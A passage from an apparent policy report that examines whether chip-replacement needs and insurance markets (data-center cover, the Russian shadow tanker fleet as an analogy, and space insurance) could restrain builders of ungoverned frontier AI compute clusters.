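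This disagreement is partly about which costs to count. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks chips' useful lives are much shorter than five or six years. He calls a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, its running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in it. Zuckerberg considers only whether a chip he already owns is worth running. For the reference cluster, the purchase price spread over four years is about $2.85 per chip-hour, while electricity costs about 50 cents. A chip that earned $2 an hour would therefore fail Brightman's test but still be well worth running.

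The owner of an existing ungoverned cluster would reason as Zuckerberg does. Rajgopal is right that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove the accounting correct or the investment wise, but neither matters much to an owner with no shareholders and no need for profit.

### Rents, resale and failures

Rental prices give outsiders the best check on a chip's economic life. Owners who assumed a three-year life would have written off the earliest H100s in late 2025, at about the bottom of the rental market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the trading platform Ornn quoted $3.28 in September 2026, about half the rent of the newer B200. Quotes vary widely, and for mid-October EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions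 at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual deals and $3.53 for advertised rates. Even at $2.74, a four-year-old H100 rented around the clock would bring in $24,000 a year.

So three years was too short, at least during a shortage, but it is harder to say whether six is too long. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, found that every Nvidia model it tracked was renting for more than it would under a steady six-year decline, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares listed prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The figures are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month, but they fit an economic life that gradually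 ends sometime after six years better than one that ends at three.

The market turned in November 2026, when suppliers began discounting unsold servers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays one executive's statement that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. Burry warned of further falls if the reports were true. The public indices moved much less. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites index companies that still called prices relatively stable in early December. The index companies' data come mostly from neoclouds and miss much of what the hyperscalers do.

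Resale prices would be better evidence of how fast AI chips lose value, but few used chips are sold. Rajgopal warns that with so few sales, prices swing with every shortage and glut and can be misleadingly high or low. Almost all the evidence so far comes from a shortage, and a long glut could still prove Burry right.

Old chips keep their value especially well where buyers can't freely get new ones. In China, where American export controls block sales of Nvidia's best products, one seller in October 2026 was offering H200 machines only on five-year contracts, according to SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026). Those contracts would run until 2031, when the H200 will be seven years old. SMM reports asking prices, so the offer may not have found takers. But an ungoverned builder whose suppliers refused a second order would be in a similar position, and would probably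 keep its old chips running long after a competitor able to buy new ones had scrapped them.

Physical wear ultimately limits how long chips last, but operators publish little about it. Meta gave one of the few detailed accounts in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory caused about 220 interruptions. If each interruption had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The real loss was probably smaller, because some chips work again after a restart or repair. Rubin chips may fail at a different rate. At 9% a year, the reference cluster would lose about 27,000 of its 300,000 chips in the first year. Without replacements, just over two-thirds would still work after four years, which is a serious loss of capacity. Losses would be harder to contain in orbit, where nobody can make repairs.

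### What replacement costs

Depreciation on the reference cluster's $30 billion of hardware is $10 billion a year if spread over three years, or $5 billion a year over six. Debt secured on chips typically runs for five years, by which time lenders expect the chips to have depreciated to zero, according to the Bloomberg report in Carrier Management. Although depreciation spreads the cost over several years, the builder pays the whole $30 billion at the start, then nothing more for chips until the next purchase, apart from spares.

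Suppose the owner replaces the hardware every four years, the useful life that Microsoft and Alphabet assumed in their accounts before they lengthened it. Over twelve years of operation, the owner would buy hardware three times, in years 0, 4 and 8, for a total of $90 billion at constant prices. The remaining $20 billion of the original cost, for networking, land, building and power, brings the total to $110 billion if none of it needs replacing. An owner who set aside the money for all three purchases at the start, and earned 5% a year above inflation on the unspent part, would need about $75 billion for the hardware.

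Constant prices are a simplification, because the cost of a given amount of computing falls quickly. An owner who wanted only the original capacity would pay less than $30 billion the second time, though Rajgopal points out that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. Staying at the frontier would cost far more, because Epoch AI found that the record capacity at a single site doubles every seven months. At that rate, the largest site would have four times the capacity after 14 months and more than a hundred times after four years. That pace may well not last, but even at half of it, the reference cluster would fall well behind the largest sites before many of its chips had worn out.

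A supplier, a bank or customs officers can block each new purchase, and the bank may screen the payment against sanctions lists. The rules can also change between orders. In late 2026 the United States began to require permission for shipments of advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries, and announced a wider clampdown on data centers that rent restricted hardware to Chinese firms. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* describes operators in the region looking for American customers for computing they had expected to rent to Chinese ones. Those operators still had their chips, but the ones in the four countries could no longer count on getting more.

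If each of the three purchases had an independent 80% chance of going through, all three would succeed only about half the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a builder who had succeeded once would know which sellers were willing, while governments would know that the cluster existed. The chances would also depend on the market, since a supplier with many unsold servers has more to lose by turning a customer away than one with a waiting list.

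### A builder who buys only once

All of this assumes the builder wants the cluster to last. Someone who wants to train a single model, or use a cluster for a few years, can buy the chips once and won't need a supplier to replace $30 billion of hardware.

One purchase goes a long way. Assume that each of the 300,000 chips sustains 10^15 operations a second, a cautious figure for the Rubin generation. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster would perform

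300,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 operations.

That is about 260 times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, which the cluster would reach in a little over nine hours. Real projects also use computing power for experiments, failed runs and further training of the finished model, so a whole programme would take more than 100 days, but a four-year chip life is long enough for several programmes.

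The model also outlives the hardware. Its owner can copy it and run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than it took to train, so a government that blocked the purchase in year 4 would not undo what the cluster had produced by then. How much the need for replacement constrains a builder therefore depends on the aim:

| Aim | Large purchases needed | If suppliers refuse the later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model | One | No effect |
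| Run one's own models for a few years | One, plus spares | Capacity shrinks slowly |
| Rent out computing for a decade | About three | Customers leave for cheaper, newer chips |
| Stay at the frontier | A larger one every year or two | The cluster falls behind within a year or two |

Refusing to supply replacement hardware would therefore work best against a commercial operator, who already has the strongest reasons to stay on good terms with regulators. It would not stop the first training run, which a plan to halt frontier AI development everywhere, such as Barnett and Scher's, would most need to prevent. Financiers and suppliers would have to refuse the first hardware purchase to stop that run.

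A one-time buyer would still need outside suppliers to replace chips, power supplies, pumps and optical cables that fail. If it worried about being cut off, it could order spares at the start. Spare chips and servers equal to a tenth of the cluster would cost about $3 billion. Parts such as pumps and cables come from many manufacturers, so it would matter less if one of them refused to sell than if Nvidia did.

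Vendor support is harder to stockpile. Nvidia's engineers help large customers find faults that appear only when many chips work together, and an operator without that help would need its own skilled staff or have to accept more lost time. Losing software updates would cause less trouble at first, because installed drivers would keep working and much of the software for training models is open source. But if Nadella is right that better software keeps old hardware productive, an owner without Nvidia's updates would lose some of that extra life. The owner would also have to fix bugs and security holes without Nvidia's help.

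## Insurance for data centers, and what the Russian tanker fleet shows

An owner who may never be able to replace its chips has a strong reason to protect them. A fire in a hall holding a tenth of the reference cluster would put $3 billion of chips and servers at risk. Owners of large sites usually insure against such losses, and their lenders expect them to. Insurers could therefore stop a project by refusing cover, but only if the builder needed cover and couldn't get it elsewhere.

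Governments have already tried to control the Russian oil trade through its insurers. Since December 2022, the G7 countries and their allies have let Western firms insure tankers carrying Russian crude only if the oil sells at or below a set price. Russia responded by building up its own fleet and insurance, and several research groups publish monthly figures on the results.

### What a large site insures

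During construction, one policy pays for damage to the unfinished works and for income lost if the damage delays the opening. Cargo insurance covers equipment, including the chips, on its way to the site. A finished site needs property insurance for its buildings and machines, and business interruption insurance for the income it loses during repairs. Liability insurance pays others harmed by the site, such as an injured contractor. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so an owner in a dangerous region has to buy separate cover for it.

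Property insurance accounts for the largest sums, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*. S&P expects construction alone to have an insurable value of $10 billion to $30 billion at some sites, while the largest bridges and tunnels need $5 billion to $10 billion of cover. Reinsurer Swiss Re's research institute puts construction at more than $20 billion for some sites, and at double that with the technology installed, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Powering AI Create Unprecedented Risk Accumulation Challenges for Insurers* (2026). The reference cluster is similar, at $20 billion without its chips and servers and $50 billion with them.

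S&P expects data centers to generate $10 billion in new premiums in 2026, about twice what the world's aviation insurers collect in a year. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Offer a Potential $10 Billion Windfall for Insurers* (2026) describes the same $10 billion as the size of the whole market, which fits better with Swiss Re's estimate that all data center premiums total $10.6 billion and will reach $24.2 billion by 2030.

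Insurance costs little compared with a cluster's other expenses, and finding enough insurers is the harder problem. S&P values the world's 11,000 or so data centers at more than $2 trillion for insurance purposes. Dividing Swiss Re's premium figure by that value gives a rate of about 0.5% a year, or very roughly $250 million for the reference cluster. A new site with no loss history might pay more, but even double that would be far below the cluster's $1.3 billion electricity bill.

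### How insurers share one site

Underwriting capacity is the most that insurers together will cover on a single risk. S&P reports that some large insurers now offer limits in the low single-digit billions of dollars for one data center. At $2 billion each, 25 insurers would be needed to cover the reference cluster in full.

A broker or lead insurer therefore assembles a group of insurers. For $20 billion of cover, some might agree to pay the first $2 billion of any loss, others the next $3 billion, and so on up to the limit. Each insurer can then buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. An insurer that has promised $1 billion might keep $100 million of the risk and pass on the rest. A $3 billion fire would then cost dozens of firms a bearable amount each. This arrangement also slows the owner's claims. The law firm Bracewell warns in Law360 (2026) that layers of insurers and policies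 make claims more complicated.

Most of the largest reinsurers are based in Europe, Bermuda or the United States. An insurer in a small offshore state could issue the policy for a cluster, but it would have to pass nearly all of the risk on to reinsurers, and the governments that regulate the largest ones could tell them not to take it.

Even owners of supervised sites insure them for much less than they are worth. Patricia Kwan of S&P estimates in ENR, a construction magazine, that the insured part is "only a third, maybe at best half" of a campus's value. For the reference cluster, that would be $17 billion to $25 billion. Owners may choose to leave some of this gap because a single accident is unlikely to destroy a whole campus. But S&P also attributes it to a shortage of insurance capacity, and expects owners to keep bearing much of the risk to computing equipment and to income once a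 site is running. Hyperscalers do this partly through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent group. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, the loss stays inside the group, so only a group that could afford the loss can rely on a captive.

### Why lenders insist on cover

A fire can destroy a lender's collateral and stop the rent on the same day. Loan agreements therefore commonly require the borrower to insure the site and give the lender first claim on any payout. Insurance matters less when a rich company has promised to pay whatever happens, as SpaceX did for its leased chips. Lenders probably accept campuses insured for only half their value because of such promises.

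A builder without a guarantor would need more insurance than Meta does and would find it harder to get. Insurers would want to know who owned the site and would send engineers to inspect its wiring and fire protection. They would also have to consider that a government might seize or attack the cluster.

### Sanctions clauses

International insurance policies commonly include a sanctions clause. Under the standard London wording, the insurer owes nothing to the extent that paying would expose it to sanctions. The policy may stay in force, so an owner can hold a valid-looking certificate and still receive nothing after an accident.

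The English High Court read a sanctions clause narrowly in *Mamancochet Mining v Aegis* (2018), an insurance dispute over steel stolen in Iran. The judge held that the insurers could withhold payment only if the law prohibited it, and that a risk of trouble with the authorities was not enough. He also held that the clause suspended their duty to pay but did not cancel it.

On that reading, the clause would not affect most ungoverned clusters today, since no sanctions programme appears to list people for unsupervised computing. An insurer might still decline to cover a cluster, but once it had signed, it could not refuse to pay a claim just because it had become nervous.

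If a government put the owner on a sanctions list during the policy, the cover would stop at once and the lenders would lose their protection. Reinsurance contracts usually contain the same clause. An offshore insurer that was free to pay could therefore face a claim of many billions alone because its reinsurers were barred from paying.

European Commission guidance, summarised in PortNews' *EU confirms insurers can pay third-party claims*, requires EU insurers to end, not just suspend, a ship's policy once the EU has blacklisted it. They may still pay third parties for damage the ship did before it was blacklisted.

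### Liability clubs and the price cap

A tanker owner needs liability insurance above all, because an oil spill can cost far more than the ship. Most owners get it from protection and indemnity clubs, associations in which shipowners insure one another. The clubs of the International Group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share large claims, buy reinsurance together and can cover up to $1 billion for a single oil spill. An international convention requires tankers with large oil cargoes to carry a certificate of insurance, and a port can turn away a ship without one.

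The clubs and their reinsurers gave Western governments a way to influence oil that never touched Western territory. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, promoted the price cap in 2022 as a substitute for a complete ban on maritime services, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Moves Closer to a Full Ban on Russian Oil Shipping Services* (2026). A complete ban could have taken so much oil off the market that prices rose everywhere. Under the cap, European insurers, shipowners and traders could keep working if the cargo sold at or below the limit. Insurers don't normally see the contract for the oil, so they relied on written assurances about the price.

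The price cap on Russian crude started at $60 a barrel. The EU, Britain, Japan and others lowered it in 2025 without the United States. By February 2026 it was $44.10, while similar Iraqi crude sold for $64 (Reuters, *EU seeks G7 coordination on maritime services ban on Russian seaborne oil*, The Straits Times). On a cargo of a million barrels, that difference is about $20 million. Russia wouldn't gain all of it, because buyers demand a discount for the trouble of handling Russian oil, but it still had a good reason to do without Western insurers.

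### How Russia replaced Western cover

Russia turned to the shadow fleet, made up mostly of old tankers with obscure owners. Defence24's *Russia's shadow fleet* puts Russia's spending on such ships since spring 2022 at about $10 billion, and cites an investigation that traced about 230 of them to former Western owners. In October 2026, 93% of the shadow tankers carrying Russian oil were more than 15 years old, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), a monthly survey from Kyiv. Insurance on the ship itself hardly matters when the ship is nearly worn out, because the owner loses little if it sinks, but an oil spill may do great damage to the coast it reaches.

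Russian insurers took over part of the liability cover, with support from the Russian National Reinsurance Company, which the central bank owns. The central bank raised the company's capital to 300 billion roubles in 2022, after foreign reinsurers withdrew. That is a few billion dollars, enough in principle to pay for a serious spill. A foreign government would still have to trust the company to pay, and sanctions might block the payment.

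FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026) reports that KSE Institute found Russian insurance on 78 of the 184 shadow tankers it tracked in October (42%), up from 52 of 166 in August (31%). The other 106 ships in October had another insurer, an unknown one or none. Defence24 cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research group, that 60% of the fleet had no insurance. Norwegian authorities also accused a company called Ro Marine of issuing forged insurance documents to ships, including tankers in the Russian trade.

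Under pressure from the EU, Britain and the United States, Barbados and Palau removed all the Russian tankers from their flag registers and Panama removed most of them, according to Babel's *Study*. Some ships then sailed under false flags, which made them easier to stop because a foreign navy may board a ship with no genuine nationality. Since then, many have moved openly to the Russian flag. Wickenden (2026) reports in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), that 40 shadow vessels still used false flags at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same year, Russian-flagged tankers' share of the Russian oil carried by the shadow fleet rose from 6% to 47%.

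European states have boarded some tankers. Finland boarded the Eagle S in 2024 on suspicion that it had damaged undersea cables, and France boarded the Boracay in 2025.

### What happened to the oil

Well over half of Russia's seaborne oil now travels without Western ships or insurers. The estimates differ mainly in which tankers they count. The maritime data company Windward, whose figures appear in FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026), counts only sanctioned ships, while the other two estimates also include shadow tankers that no government has sanctioned.

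| Estimate | Month in 2026 | Tankers counted | Share of Russia's seaborne oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSE Institute | October | All shadow tankers | 67% |
| Wickenden (CREA) | October | All shadow tankers | 63% |
| Windward, from FleetLeaks | September | Sanctioned tankers | 55% (63% for crude alone) |

In Wickenden's figures, tankers with an owner or insurer in the G7 or an allied country carried the other 37%. He also finds that ships under sanctions carried 60% of the total. Insurers in the countries that sanctioned these ships are not allowed to cover them, whatever the price of the cargo, but the ships kept sailing.

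Estimates of the fleet's size vary more widely. Defence24 gives 600 to 1,000 ships and cites a CSIS count of 591. The EU's blacklist had reached 673 by July 2026, according to gCaptain's *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*. KSE Institute's much smaller figure covers only tankers that carried Russian oil in one month.

The effect on Russia's income is harder to isolate. The EU said Russian state revenue from oil and gas fell by 24% in 2025 and credited its sanctions, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Calls for Maritime Service Ban Targeting Russia's Shadow Tanker Fleet* (2026). World oil prices also fell that year, so sanctions can't account for the whole drop. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed prices back up. Russia's seaborne crude earned €352 million a day in October, the most in any month of Wickenden's data, which begin in January 2022. Bloomberg's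 tanker data, reported in LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), also show a wartime record of $2.76 billion for one week late that month.

Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30 a barrel on crude, with lower caps on oil products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25% in October. But when a tanker has no Western insurer, owner or trader, nobody involved in the deal has to check the price, so full enforcement would require some other means of control.

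Physical danger has affected insured shipping more abruptly than the cap did. London insurers extended their high-risk zone to nearly the whole Black Sea in September 2026, after attacks on merchant ships. The extra premium for loading oil there reached $2.90 a barrel, up from 90 cents at the end of 2025, according to The Insider's *Russian diesel exports via the Black Sea fall to zero* (2026). EU-owned tankers pulled back, and FleetLeaks reports that sanctioned ships carried all the Russian crude from the main terminal at Novorossiysk that month.

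### The EU's proposed bans

In February 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the cap with a full ban on maritime services for Russian crude. Greece, which has a powerful shipping industry, and Malta, which has Europe's largest ship register, both objected. They argued that a ban without the rest of the G7 would strengthen the shadow fleet and shift business to Chinese and Indian competitors, according to Euronews (2026). EU sanctions need unanimous approval. In April the EU included the ban in its 20th sanctions package but postponed it indefinitely, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Defers its Plan to Fully Ban Maritime Services for Russian Oil* (2026). The rise in oil prices then strengthened the ban's opponents, and it was still on hold in August.

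The EU has since turned to Russia's replacement insurers. In mid-November it sanctioned Balance Insurance, a Moscow company, for covering a blacklisted tanker (Schuler, 2026, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*). A week later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed banning every tanker insured in Russia. The Commission had not explained how it would enforce the ban (PortNews, 2026, *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions*), and all 27 member states would have to agree. The immediate effect would probably be small, since S&P found no Russian-insured tankers among those unloading in the Netherlands in November, according to FleetLeaks.

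Meanwhile, LB.ua reports that the United States was considering letting legitimate operators buy blacklisted tankers and use them freely. A coalition against ungoverned clusters could split in the same way, with some governments protecting their own industries. Insurance premiums would give those governments little reason to hold out, however, because $250 million a year spread over dozens of insurers is very little compared with what Greek shipowners stand to lose.

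### Where a data center differs from a tanker

Officials check a tanker's papers many times. It needs a flag, it calls at ports, and it passes through straits where coastal states may ask for proof of insurance. A data center stays in one place, so once its chips have cleared customs, the host government may be the only one able to inspect it, and a host that wants the cluster can overlook missing insurance. Being refused insurance would therefore disrupt a data center's daily operations less than a tanker's.

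However, a cluster cannot move to another country when its host government gives in to pressure, whereas a tanker can change flags. KSE Institute found that 20 of the 41 tankers that carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag after December 2025 had come from the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 of the 41 had already left Equatorial Guinea's register.

The two kinds of insurance also protect different people. Coastal states demand liability cover because they would have to deal with a wreck. After the Russian gas tanker Arctic Metagaz exploded in March 2026, it drifted in the Mediterranean for more than a month, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to handle the consequences, according to Babel. If the reference cluster burned down, nearly all of the loss would fall on its owner and lenders, so other governments would have little reason to ask whether it was insured. A model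 trained there could harm outsiders, but property insurance would not pay for that. A government could require AI developers to insure against such harm, as tanker owners insure against spills, but it could enforce this only where it could reach the developer or its customers.

Russia's substitute insurance for tankers would be difficult to copy for a cluster. A tanker needs perhaps $1 billion of liability cover, and a state reinsurer that collects premiums from hundreds of ships can expect only a few to have accidents in any year. An insurer of one $50 billion site can't spread its risk this way. Russia's state reinsurer would need more than ten times its 2022 capital to cover the total loss of such a site.

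The shadow fleet also pays for itself. Defence24 cites an estimate that the fleet's oil revenue is $87 billion to $100 billion a year, many times the $10 billion that Russia spent on ships. A cluster that trained only its owner's models would earn nothing to offset its risks, and its equipment would be new and expensive when those risks began.

### Who could do without cover

An owner who pays in cash has no lender to require insurance. Suppose the chance of losing the entire cluster were 0.5% a year, the same as the estimated premium rate and probably too high for a well-built site. The chance of losing it over four years would be about 2%, and the expected loss would be $250 million a year. Anyone prepared to stake $50 billion on training an AI model is already taking much larger risks. Any copies of the model kept elsewhere would also survive a fire after training.

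Governments could do without insurance even more easily, since many already bear the risk to their own buildings. A state that owned a cluster could pay for repairs out of its budget, so its reinsurer would not need to hold $50 billion in advance. The state might still be unable to get the replacement chips.

A large company could insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns, or absorb the loss, as hyperscalers already do for much of the value of their sites. It would still need ordinary liability cover for its workers and contractors, but the sums involved are small enough for a local insurer.

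A builder who depends on project lenders could not go uninsured without a rich guarantor. In principle, the lenders could take on the risk themselves and charge more interest. If the yearly chance of total loss were 0.5%, an extra half a percentage point would roughly cover it, or $150 million a year on a $30 billion loan. But an ungoverned site could also be seized or attacked, and lenders have no loss records they could use to price that risk. They also already have other reasons to refuse the loan.

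A cluster on a ship is the closest parallel to the tankers. Its owner would want a flag, and might need liability cover to enter a port for repairs. A self-funded owner could keep the ship at sea for most of its working life, or find a state willing to accept an obscure insurer's certificate, as some already do for tankers. An owner who had borrowed would still need insurance that its lenders accept.

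## The space insurance market and computing in orbit

Insurers collect about $500 million a year in premiums for rockets and satellites, a twentieth of what they collect for data centers on land. They could not insure a frontier cluster in orbit for anything near its full value, which is a serious problem for a builder whose lenders require insurance. But SpaceX, which has the largest plans for computing in orbit, doesn't usually insure its satellites.

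### What space insurers cover

A satellite's owner can buy three main kinds of insurance. Launch insurance pays if the rocket destroys the satellite or leaves it in the wrong orbit, and it often continues through the first months of testing in space. In-orbit insurance then covers breakdowns and collisions, usually for a year at a time. Third-party liability insurance compensates other people, such as the owner of a house or satellite hit by debris.

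Satellites can still fail after reaching orbit. The insurance broker Gallagher attributes most of the claims from 2023 and 2024 to faults that appeared after the satellite separated from its rocket but before it entered normal service (*Space market update Q4 2025*, 2026).

A broker assembles cover for a satellite from many insurers, much as for a data center. Some shares go to agents who commit money for several insurers, including members of the Lloyd's of London market. Insurers often agree to a policy 6 to 24 months before they earn the premium, according to Insurance Insider's *SpainSat loss jolts space insurance market after brief return to profit* (2026). A government that objected to a launch would therefore have time to warn the insurers off.

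### A market that one satellite can upset

Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stay above the same point on the equator. A small number of large satellites in this orbit account for much of the insured value, so a few failures can wipe out a year's premium income. In 2023 and 2024 insurers faced claims of nearly $2 billion, while Insurance Insider puts their premiums at $500 million to $550 million a year. Insurers raised their rates by 50% to 150%. Brit, Hiscox and Volante left the market, Canopius stopped taking new space business, and Munich Re cut back.

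The bill later fell to about $1.5 billion because some damaged satellites were in better shape than insurers had feared and because insurers negotiated settlements. Insurers still owed roughly $1.40 for every dollar of premium from those two years.

Claims were very low in 2025, and Gallagher expected insurers to make about $500 million in net profit. That is nearly a normal year's premiums, so the higher rates had probably also raised premium income above its usual level. The profits drew the former Hiscox and Volante teams back under new names, Phemis and Aesir Space, and two more newcomers prepared to start in 2026. As a broker, Gallagher has an interest in telling customers that cover is plentiful, but it also warned that several heavily insured satellites had not yet reached their final orbits.

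SpainSat, a Spanish military communications satellite, became a total loss in January 2026 after being damaged in orbit. The claim was for €352 million ($405 million), about four-fifths of the profit Gallagher had expected for 2025. Prices, which had begun to fall, rose again. But by March Insurance Insider had found no sign that insurers were leaving, and the firms that supply their capital remained broadly supportive. The market was still small in late November, when *SpaceX's million-satellite license* (Sellers 2026) put its capacity at "well under $1 billion".

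Market-research firms have valued space insurance much higher, at more than $4 billion, and the headline of *The $6 billion space insurance market faces its biggest stress test yet* (Recamara, 2026) gives a higher figure still. Neither total can be the annual premiums for rockets and satellites. If insurers had been collecting $6 billion a year, claims of $2 billion over two years would have taken only a sixth of their income, and they would have had little reason to leave or to double their prices. These totals may include the value of the satellites themselves or premiums from other kinds of business. The $500 million figure, which Reuters' *Space startups seek insurance for orbital AI data centers* attributes to industry executives and the insurer Axa XL, fits the losses much better.

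### Insuring the reference cluster in orbit

SpaceX's first design for a computing satellite, AI1, carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. Matching the reference cluster's one gigawatt would take about 8,300 of these satellites, each carrying $3.6 million of chips and servers. SpaceX's Starlink internet network, the largest in orbit, had just over 11,000 satellites in November 2026.

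Insurers negotiate space premiums case by case and seldom publish them, so the rates in this table are assumptions. The lowest rate is roughly the yearly rate for data centers on land, and insuring a launch would probably cost much more.

| Premium rate | Premium on $30 billion of hardware | Compared with the market's yearly premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $150 million | 0.3 times |
| 1.7% | $500 million | Equal |
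| 5% | $1.5 billion | 3 times |
| 10% | $3 billion | 6 times |

The size of the possible claim is a bigger obstacle than the premium. A builder who can raise $50 billion might find another $1.5 billion for the premium, but a total loss of the hardware would cost insurers 60 years of premiums at the current rate. Insurers have less than $1 billion of capacity, so they could cover less than a thirtieth of that loss.

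An operator would split the cluster across several rockets, though. If each rocket carried 50 satellites, one launch would put $180 million of chips and servers at risk, less than half the SpainSat loss. At a 5% rate, the premium would be $9 million. The satellites' other parts and the launch would add to the insured value, but even if they doubled it to $360 million, the market could cover it. Gallagher reports that insurers compete hardest for launches with low sums at stake, and that many can't get as large a share as they want.

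The cluster would need about 167 such launches. If the launches took two years, premiums at 5% would be $750 million a year for the chips and servers alone, one and a half times what the whole market collects now. That much business could attract more insurers, as the high prices of 2024 did. The market is small partly because few owners want insurance, so its current size is a poor guide to how much it could cover if orbital clusters became common.

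### Failures that would hit every satellite

More capital would help less with a risk that all the satellites share. Suppose first that each satellite has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The owner would lose about 417 of the 8,333 satellites a year, with $1.5 billion of chips and servers on board. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the number would vary from year to year, would be

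√(8,333 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 20 satellites,

or about $72 million. An owner could plan for such steady losses by launching spares. Insurance would add little, because the insurer would charge at least $1.5 billion a year to cover them.

If there is also a 1% yearly chance that a single cause disables the entire cluster, the average cost is only $300 million a year, but insurers would face one claim of $30 billion if that happened. They could limit what they pay for any one cause or exclude some causes. The owner would then bear the one loss too large to handle by launching spares.

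A design fault is the simplest example, because thousands of identical satellites could all have the same weak part. SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, a June 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, also describes solar storms, which can damage power systems, propulsion and communications. It adds that a cyberattack could disable many satellites at once and start a chain of collisions that made their orbits unusable for a long time. Spreading the cluster over several altitudes might limit the damage from a collision, but it would not protect against a faulty part or a software attack.

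Insurers also have little experience on which to base a price. SpaceX concedes that the effects of space on AI computing equipment are untested.

### Borrowers need the cover

SpaceX told investors in the same filing that it does "not typically obtain insurance coverage" for its satellites, payloads or launch vehicles, and that it bears the full cost of losing them. This makes sense because SpaceX has thousands of similar satellites and its own rockets, so it can replace a few lost satellites on the next launch. No insurer could cover the whole fleet.

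SpaceX's lenders evidently accepted this arrangement. The company owed $29.1 billion when it applied to list its shares, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*. But lenders to SpaceX as a whole can rely on its income from launches and internet subscriptions, which a startup doesn't have. Even so, when SpaceX later leased chips, lenders tried to bar it from sending them to space.

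Several startups have begun asking about cover for orbital data centers. In June 2026, four brokers and underwriters and three space companies told Reuters about preliminary talks. One of the startups, Lonestar Data Holdings, had recently briefed about 25 insurers from the Lloyd's market. Kasey Roh of Upstage AI, which makes AI tools for insurers, said the talks had not reached pricing and were still about whether anyone could model the risk at all. The chief executive of another startup, Orbital, said it was difficult to value chips that go out of date quickly and might not survive well in space.

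David Wade, a space underwriter at the insurer Atrium, expected little demand until these companies borrowed to expand, and told Reuters that for now "the insurance needs are very limited". Venture capital investors already accept that they may lose everything, so they have less reason than a lender to insist on a policy. Gallagher also observed that few newer space companies insure their satellites after launch, because they dislike the prices and the demanding application process.

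The small insurance market therefore constrains companies that borrow against the project itself far more than it constrains others. A startup seeking project loans for a gigawatt cluster in orbit would have trouble getting enough insurance to satisfy its lenders, even if no government objected. A company that could pay for the cluster, or borrow on the strength of its other business, could fly it uninsured and keep spares ready.

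### Compulsory liability cover

Governments require liability insurance even of companies that borrow nothing, because the governments themselves may have to pay for accidents. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite, arranges its launch or provides the launch site must compensate foreign victims for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. For damage to another satellite in orbit, the state pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million.

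Most of the main launching states pass part of this risk on to the launch company and keep the rest:

| State | What the launch company must provide | What happens above that amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Insurance or other proof of funds, up to $500 million for harm to third parties | The government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, if Congress approves the money |
| France | Insurance or another guarantee, up to a threshold of €50 million to €70 million | The state guarantees the rest |
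| Japan | Insurance or other security, in an amount that depends on the rocket and site | The government can agree by contract to cover more, up to a limit |

Russia's space law and China's rules for civil launches also require liability insurance. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, calculates the largest loss it considers reasonably likely for each launch, and the company must cover that amount up to the limit. Congress has several times renewed the government's promise to share larger losses, always for a limited period.

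None of these sums would deter someone with $50 billion to spend. American law accepts proof of funds in place of a policy, so a rich builder wouldn't need a willing insurer. The requirement matters more for the launch licence it comes with than for its cost, because to get a licence the company must tell a government what it is launching, where and for whom.

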